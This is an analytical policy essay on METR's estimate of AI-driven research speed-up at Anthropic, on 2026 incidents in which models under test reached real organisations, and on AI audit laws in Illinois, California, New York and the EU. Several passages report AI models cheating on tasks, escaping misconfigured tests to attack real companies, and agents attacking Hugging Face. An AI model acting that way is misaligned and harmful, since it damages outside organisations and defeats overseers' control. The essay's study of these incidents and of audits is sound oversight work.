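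Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, means Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. The author thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

Surveys have a similar problem. METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work, and the median answers were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, which increases their speed more than the value of their work.

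A randomised trial should give a better answer, but trials are getting harder to run. METR (2026) tried to compare developers' work with and without AI, but some developers avoided submitting the tasks where AI would help most because they didn't want to do them by hand. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. If developers leave out these tasks, the trial will underestimate how much AI helps.

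### Objections to the measure

METR acknowledged that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. For example, if the index rose by 19 points in the latest year and the earlier rate was 10 points a year, progress accelerated by a factor of 1.9. If 10 was a temporary low and the normal rate was 13, the factor is less than 1.5.

The choice of trend matters too. Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, has compared several descriptions of capability growth, including a straight line, a line with one bend and an exponential curve. Assuming a bend in October 2025 gives a single factor for the whole period since then. If growth is exponential instead, there was no sudden change and the factor will keep rising, which would be much more worrying.

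METR also pointed out that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Models may improve faster on these because developers can train them on automatic scores. The index could therefore overstate progress in areas such as choosing which experiment to run. It could also understate future progress if automating more research speeds it up further.

The result was higher than several well-informed people had predicted. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The 1.9 figure and its interval are above that forecast, though METR's wider range just reaches it. thezvi was mainly surprised that others were surprised, since the companies had been describing a speed-up for months. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her organisation's review and thought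 Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as adding that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

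On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's report. She refused to give the committee the unredacted version. Her letter referred to a new essay in which Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), but didn't mention the analysis that McCandlish had promised.

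Anthropic's agreement makes it less likely that METR badly misread the data. But it isn't independent confirmation, because both organisations used the same internal figures and might have made the same mistake.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, models being tested at Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the systems of real organisations. In some cases an outside tester had misconfigured the test, so the model could act outside what should have been a closed exercise.

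Earlier reviews had anticipated parts of this. METR's October 2025 and March 2026 reviews were about catastrophic sabotage, but the cheating METR found in March was a warning that a model might use any route that helped it complete a task. METR's Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. That forecast fits the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fairly well, but it fits the misconfigured tests less well because people started those tests deliberately and misjudged only what the model could reach.

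None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so neither kind refutes a forecast that catastrophe was unlikely. But little in the reviews suggested that the tests themselves would cause harm. The categories in the risk reports may have contributed to this omission. thezvi found it odd that the core risks in Anthropic's August report excluded cyberattacks, although he understood the argument that these might not be catastrophic on their own. A reviewer who follows a developer's list of catastrophic risks can easily overlook a smaller but much more likely harm.

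The nuclear approach would have directed attention to the test's boundaries:

expected incidents = number of test runs × P(model tries to act outside the test) × P(nothing stops it, given that it tries)

In an invented example, a company that makes 50,000 runs, with one attempt in every 500 runs and an open route in one of every 100 attempts, should expect one incident. Most of the published reviews concentrated on the model's behaviour, but whether a route is open depends on ordinary network settings. An engineer can check these before each test by seeing whether a harmless program can reach the internet.

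Anthropic initially emphasized that last factor, writing in a letter to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this position, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The formula helps explain why the first statement was unsatisfactory. An open route does no harm unless a model takes it, so a misconfiguration can't explain an incident without an account of what the model did. A model might still attack a real company without a goal of doing harm, for example if the testers had told it that every target was part of an exercise. Investigators would need the model's instructions and reasoning to determine whether it had such a goal.

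More outside testing will also mean more test environments that someone can misconfigure. An audit of a developer should therefore cover the testers' systems, including the auditor's own. If an evaluator's mistake contributed to an incident, someone else should investigate it.

Auditors could make their foresight easier to judge by publishing forecasts of smaller events, with probabilities and dates. A standard way to score them is

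score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose two auditors had forecast whether a model under test would reach an outside organisation in 2026. One who gave it a 60 per cent chance would score 0.16, and one who gave it 5 per cent would score about 0.90. A single event proves little, but a few dozen would show whose warnings deserve attention. Nobody can score "very low but not negligible" this way without first deciding what number it stands for.

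METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would significantly slow Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. If Anthropic keeps reporting its index scores, including those of unreleased models, readers will be able to see by late 2027 whether progress slowed.

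## Laws that require audits, and how earlier mandates fared

METR could study the pace of research at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. No American law yet requires a frontier developer to accept an outside audit. Illinois will be the first state to require one, from January 2028, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Two earlier mandates provide some evidence on what happens when companies have to buy an audit of their technology. New York City has enforced one for hiring software since 2023, and the European Union has one for the largest online platforms.

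### What is law, and since when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main frontier AI law and has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide how far to involve outside evaluators. A July 2025 draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

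The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The act requires testing but doesn't require outsiders to do it. The provisions on outside testing are in the safety chapter of the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet the act's duties.

Three American states have passed laws that don't fully apply yet. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and doesn't require audits. Illinois's act, SB 315, takes effect the same day, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as similar to the California and New York laws, and the audit requirement as one of its few distinctive features. In September 2026 California also passed SB 813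 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one.

The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress, so no company has duties under it. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies. The White House accord is voluntary, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Its text leaves open the possibility of making its steps law later.

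| Measure and status in December 2026 | Who is examined, and how often | By whom, and who picks and pays | Against what standard | What the public gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: passed, audits from 2028 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million; yearly | A competent third party with no financial stake; the developer picks and pays | The act, including the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
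| California SB 53: in force | Same thresholds; no audit required | The developer decides whether to use outsiders | The developer's own framework | The framework, and how far outsiders took part in testing | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: passed, rules due by 2028 and 2029 | Nobody has to be audited | Designated or registered auditors; the client picks and can pay | Controls needed to comply with state law | The criteria for auditors, and a register of them | For auditors, loss of designation or registration |
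| New York RAISE Act: passed, applies from 2027 | Similar developers; no audit required | The developer decides whether to use outsiders | The developer's own framework | The framework | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice: in force | Models that could pose systemic risks, presumed above 10^25 operations; outside tests of new models, with exceptions | Qualified outside evaluators chosen by the developer; the Commission can also run tests | The model's systemic risks | Summaries, where needed to reduce those risks | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
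| White House accord: voluntary | Six signatories; no stated frequency | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", chosen by the company | Whether the company's controls work as intended | No stated duty to publish | None |

### What an Illinois auditor will check

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the act. The developer can pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the audit's result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the enacted law also includes this ban on financial interests.

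The developer can protect its secrets by making auditors work on its premises and restricting the notes they take. This is reasonable for model weights, but it could make it hard for an auditor to defend a disputed finding months later. The act would be safer if it guaranteed that the auditor's notes are kept where both sides can consult them.

The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they saw. *Audit Cards* found that most published evaluations left out much of this context, so requiring it would in itself be an improvement.

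The meaning of a good result is less clear. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, which requires the developer to write a framework and follow it. The framework must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses them. If a developer set its cyber threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, the threshold would provide no protection in the meantime. The auditor could still issue a favourable report after confirming that the developer ran its tests and that no model crossed the threshold.

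A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An auditor could then find full compliance partly because the company had relaxed a rule it was about to break. Comparing the old and new versions would reveal this, so auditors should list the year's changes even if the law doesn't require it.

The engrossed text limits the audit to the section on frameworks and transparency reports, while another section covers incident reporting. Levi and colleagues describe the enacted audit more broadly, as covering the act's obligations. The difference matters because a company could test its models well and still fail to tell the state about a serious incident, which the narrower audit would not cover.

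### Testing the company's promises or testing the model

Under the EU code, the evaluators test the model itself. They might find that it can help with a cyberattack even though the developer followed every step of its framework. A thorough audit would both test the model and check compliance with the framework, but an Illinois compliance report isn't evidence about what a model can do.

The code lets a developer skip outside testing if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. A developer using the second exemption must take the extra uncertainty into account. That exemption is a practical response to the shortage of evaluators, but it gives developers less reason to help end the shortage. Meta declined to sign the code, and companies that don't sign must show in some other way that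 they comply with the act.

The authorities' powers differ even more. The Commission can demand access to a model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Illinois's engrossed text, the state agency and the attorney general receive the auditor's report with the developer's redactions, so they may see no more than the public does. The developer has to describe what it removed and why, but the auditor has no stated right to add that a missing passage was important.

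The penalties also differ widely. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum would be $300 million, while Illinois's $3 million would be 0.03 per cent of revenue. The Illinois penalty may still be enough to make a developer commission an audit, because a moderately deep one might cost about $1 million and refusing would be very embarrassing. But it gives the developer little reason to delay a profitable model to comply with the framework.

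### New York City's hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor's main calculation is simple:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most often selected group

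If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13.

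These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and the city's rules define this narrowly. If a score is one of several criteria, it must count for more than any other or overrule conclusions that people reached in other ways. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score less weight than that, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Someone who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

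Almost all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may be that fair, but employers with bad results had a reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that the law didn't cover it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general, just as the best of three safety assessments is weak evidence about a model.

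Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and came to a similar view of the law's weaknesses. The law didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers worked out the answers among themselves. The interviews help explain how a law with an exact formula produced so few audits, though they can't establish how often this harmed applicants.

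### The comptroller's second look

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Complaints are a weak way to find violations because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of those about hiring tools never reached the department.

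In the most useful part of the review, the comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies that the department had already checked. The department had found one case of non-compliance, and the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these might be lawful, given how much discretion employers have over the law's scope. But the gap is too large for the department's low count to be good evidence that companies were complying.

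The fines were also small, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though each day could count as a separate violation. Larger fines would have made little difference while the department was identifying almost no violators.

### Audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designates these services by name, so a company can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply to it. This makes null compliance of the kind seen in New York nearly impossible. The Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023, and the first audit reports became public in late November 2024.

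The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, but the rules on independence are stricter than in Illinois. An audit firm can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

Auditors give a conclusion on each obligation. If their overall opinion isn't positive, they must recommend fixes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report stating what it has done or why it disagrees. The platform then publishes both documents after removing confidential material. This is closer to what Bogen wanted from AI audits than publishing the findings alone, although the platform can still reject a recommendation.

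Vague standards are a larger problem. Checking whether a platform offers a form for reporting illegal content is much easier than checking whether it took "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to elections or mental health. Under the Commission's audit rules, each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor doesn't have to accept them, but without an agreed alternative the company can strongly influence how it is measured. The rules also require a negative overall opinion if the platform fails a single obligation, so a missing form leads to the same overall opinion as a serious failure to control risk.

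Little of the enforcement on record can be credited to the audits. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. But it had opened that investigation in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out. Audits may have led platforms to fix other problems without a public case, but this is hard to test because every designated platform must be audited, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Researchers would need to compare audited duties with similar unaudited ones.

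### What the new laws repeat and repair

The Illinois act largely avoids New York City's problem with scope. It covers a developer if its model used more than 10^26 operations in training and its corporate group's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that used 0.7 × 10^26 operations in its original training and 0.4 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning is over the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

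Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027. These filings give officials a list, which New York City never had, of companies that should produce an audit report a year later. The main gap is that outsiders can only estimate how many operations a developer used to train a model, so a company could deny that it had exceeded the threshold. But so few developers are near the threshold that officials could ask each one.

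The new laws, like earlier mandates, set vague standards. Illinois's law is roughly the opposite of New York City's, which defined its calculation precisely but its scope loosely. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that makes sense in accounting but has no settled meaning for frontier AI safety. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave input on the Illinois and California bills, writes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

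Definitions of reportable incidents can be too narrow as well as too vague. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law ties critical incidents closely to death, injury or catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. The engrossed text of Illinois's bill uses very similar categories. An auditor could correctly find that a developer complied with the law without reporting an incident that most people would expect it to report.

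Illinois has made enforcement easier, but it still depends on the attorney general, who alone can bring a case. A missing report will be obvious, but a poor one will be hard to spot unless somebody in the attorney general's office can tell that the auditor asked easy questions, and the redactions will make that harder. The act lets the agency charge developers fees to cover its costs, which could pay for specialist staff. New York City's experience suggests that the state should use some of this money to check companies directly instead of waiting for complaints.

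The rules on choosing an auditor have the same weakness that the Gujarat trial exposed. A developer can replace a strict auditor after a year, and the engrossed text neither requires developers to rotate auditors nor restricts auditors from selling them consulting. A developer can comply with a ban on making fees depend on results and still reward a friendly auditor with next year's contract.

The White House accord goes further in one respect: it asks for a board committee to ensure that the company fixes any problems. But Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality.

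### California's auditors without audits

California has started with the supply of auditors. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their technical expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, for instance after lapses in cybersecurity or false statements in audit reports. Clients can pay these organizations market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

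From January 2029, the companion law described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) will require anyone selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California to register with the state. It will also let the public report misconduct by registered auditors. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could accept an offer the day after signing the report. Legislators may have relaxed the rule because experts are scarce, but the change removes one of the simplest protections against leniency.

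The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate that running a register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under a July 2025 version of the bill. If registration fees had to cover all of that and only 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford much more easily than a small non-profit. The state could avoid this by basing fees on each auditor's revenue.

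SB 813 changed more than AB 1405 did on its way through the legislature. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let developers obtain a safety certificate from a private body approved by the attorney general. If someone later sued over an injury, the court would have presumed a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the least demanding certifier, at a time when nobody had agreed what a certificate should require.

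Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. This is better while standards are immature, because a court can look at what the auditor did before deciding how much weight to give the audit. The final law also dropped a plan for a new state commission, proposed in the California Assembly, to develop audit standards. The agency will instead consult working groups on existing standards, so California may approve auditors before it has an agreed method for them to use.

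Illinois has adopted an audit requirement and California a scheme for designating auditors, but their dates don't fit together well. Illinois's requirement takes effect the day California's criteria are due, and California's register can come a year later. The first Illinois audits will probably take place before California has designated many auditors, if any. Illinois could later accept California's designation as evidence of an auditor's competence instead of setting up its own scheme.

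### The case against mandates

One objection to audit mandates is that there aren't enough qualified auditors. A 2025 California Assembly analysis of AB 1405 cites a letter of concern from the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, which said that the audit industry was still developing and that audits were costly. The alliance has an interest in the question because its members might have to pay for audits, but Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, also estimated that the specialised workforce was only a few hundred people. A mandate could shift them from testing models for dangerous capabilities before release to confirming that companies had published documents on time.

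The shortage is less serious for a narrow audit of a few companies. Suppose ten developers fall under the Illinois act and each annual audit takes six people three months. That is 15 person-years a year (10 × 6 × 0.25), which the existing workforce could barely handle alongside other work. A deep examination of every model and decision at all ten would need far more people. Ordinary auditors could also do much of the compliance work, since they know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures.

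Mandates can also increase the supply of auditors. Hardly any market existed for the audits required by the Digital Services Act before it was adopted, but within about two years large accounting firms had done much of the first round. Commercial firms are already preparing to audit AI. Desai describes a joint offering by the American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company that combines an established kind of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. But new firms may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability, and if a law requires a number of reports without any check on their quality, the market could fill with auditors who lack that skill.

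A stronger objection is that audit standards are immature. A law that requires audits before anyone knows what a good one looks like could lock in the checklists that Brundage and colleagues worry about, and the public may place too much trust in companies that pass. The New York City evidence doesn't weaken this objection. The city prescribed an exact formula, but most employers could treat themselves as exempt, and a favourable impact ratio didn't show that a tool chose good candidates or treated disabled applicants fairly.

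The usual reply is that waiting also has a drawback, because auditors develop standards partly by doing audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to escape this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence and letting public bodies verify it. The report argues that California now needs a stronger system of outside assessment. Its contributors include an employee of the evaluator Transluce, which could gain work from such a system, and people who have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

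The reply is convincing for duties that an auditor can already check, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether its redactions hide a serious finding, but much less so for a certificate that a model is safe. Illinois requires something close to an audit of checkable duties, and regulators could learn from the yearly reports where companies' frameworks are too vague to check. The risk is that a developer will advertise a finding of "substantial compliance" as if it were a certificate of safety.

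Federal law could also supersede state laws. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration has strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. Illinois's engrossed text lets developers comply with federal rules instead, but only if those rules are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. The White House accord wouldn't qualify in its present form because it is a promise rather than a federal rule.

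In New York City, the comptroller's second review of 32 companies revealed more about enforcement than two years of complaints had. If the Illinois audits go ahead in 2028, the state could use the same method in the first year by choosing two or three audits at random and paying a second team to repeat parts of them with the same access the first team had.
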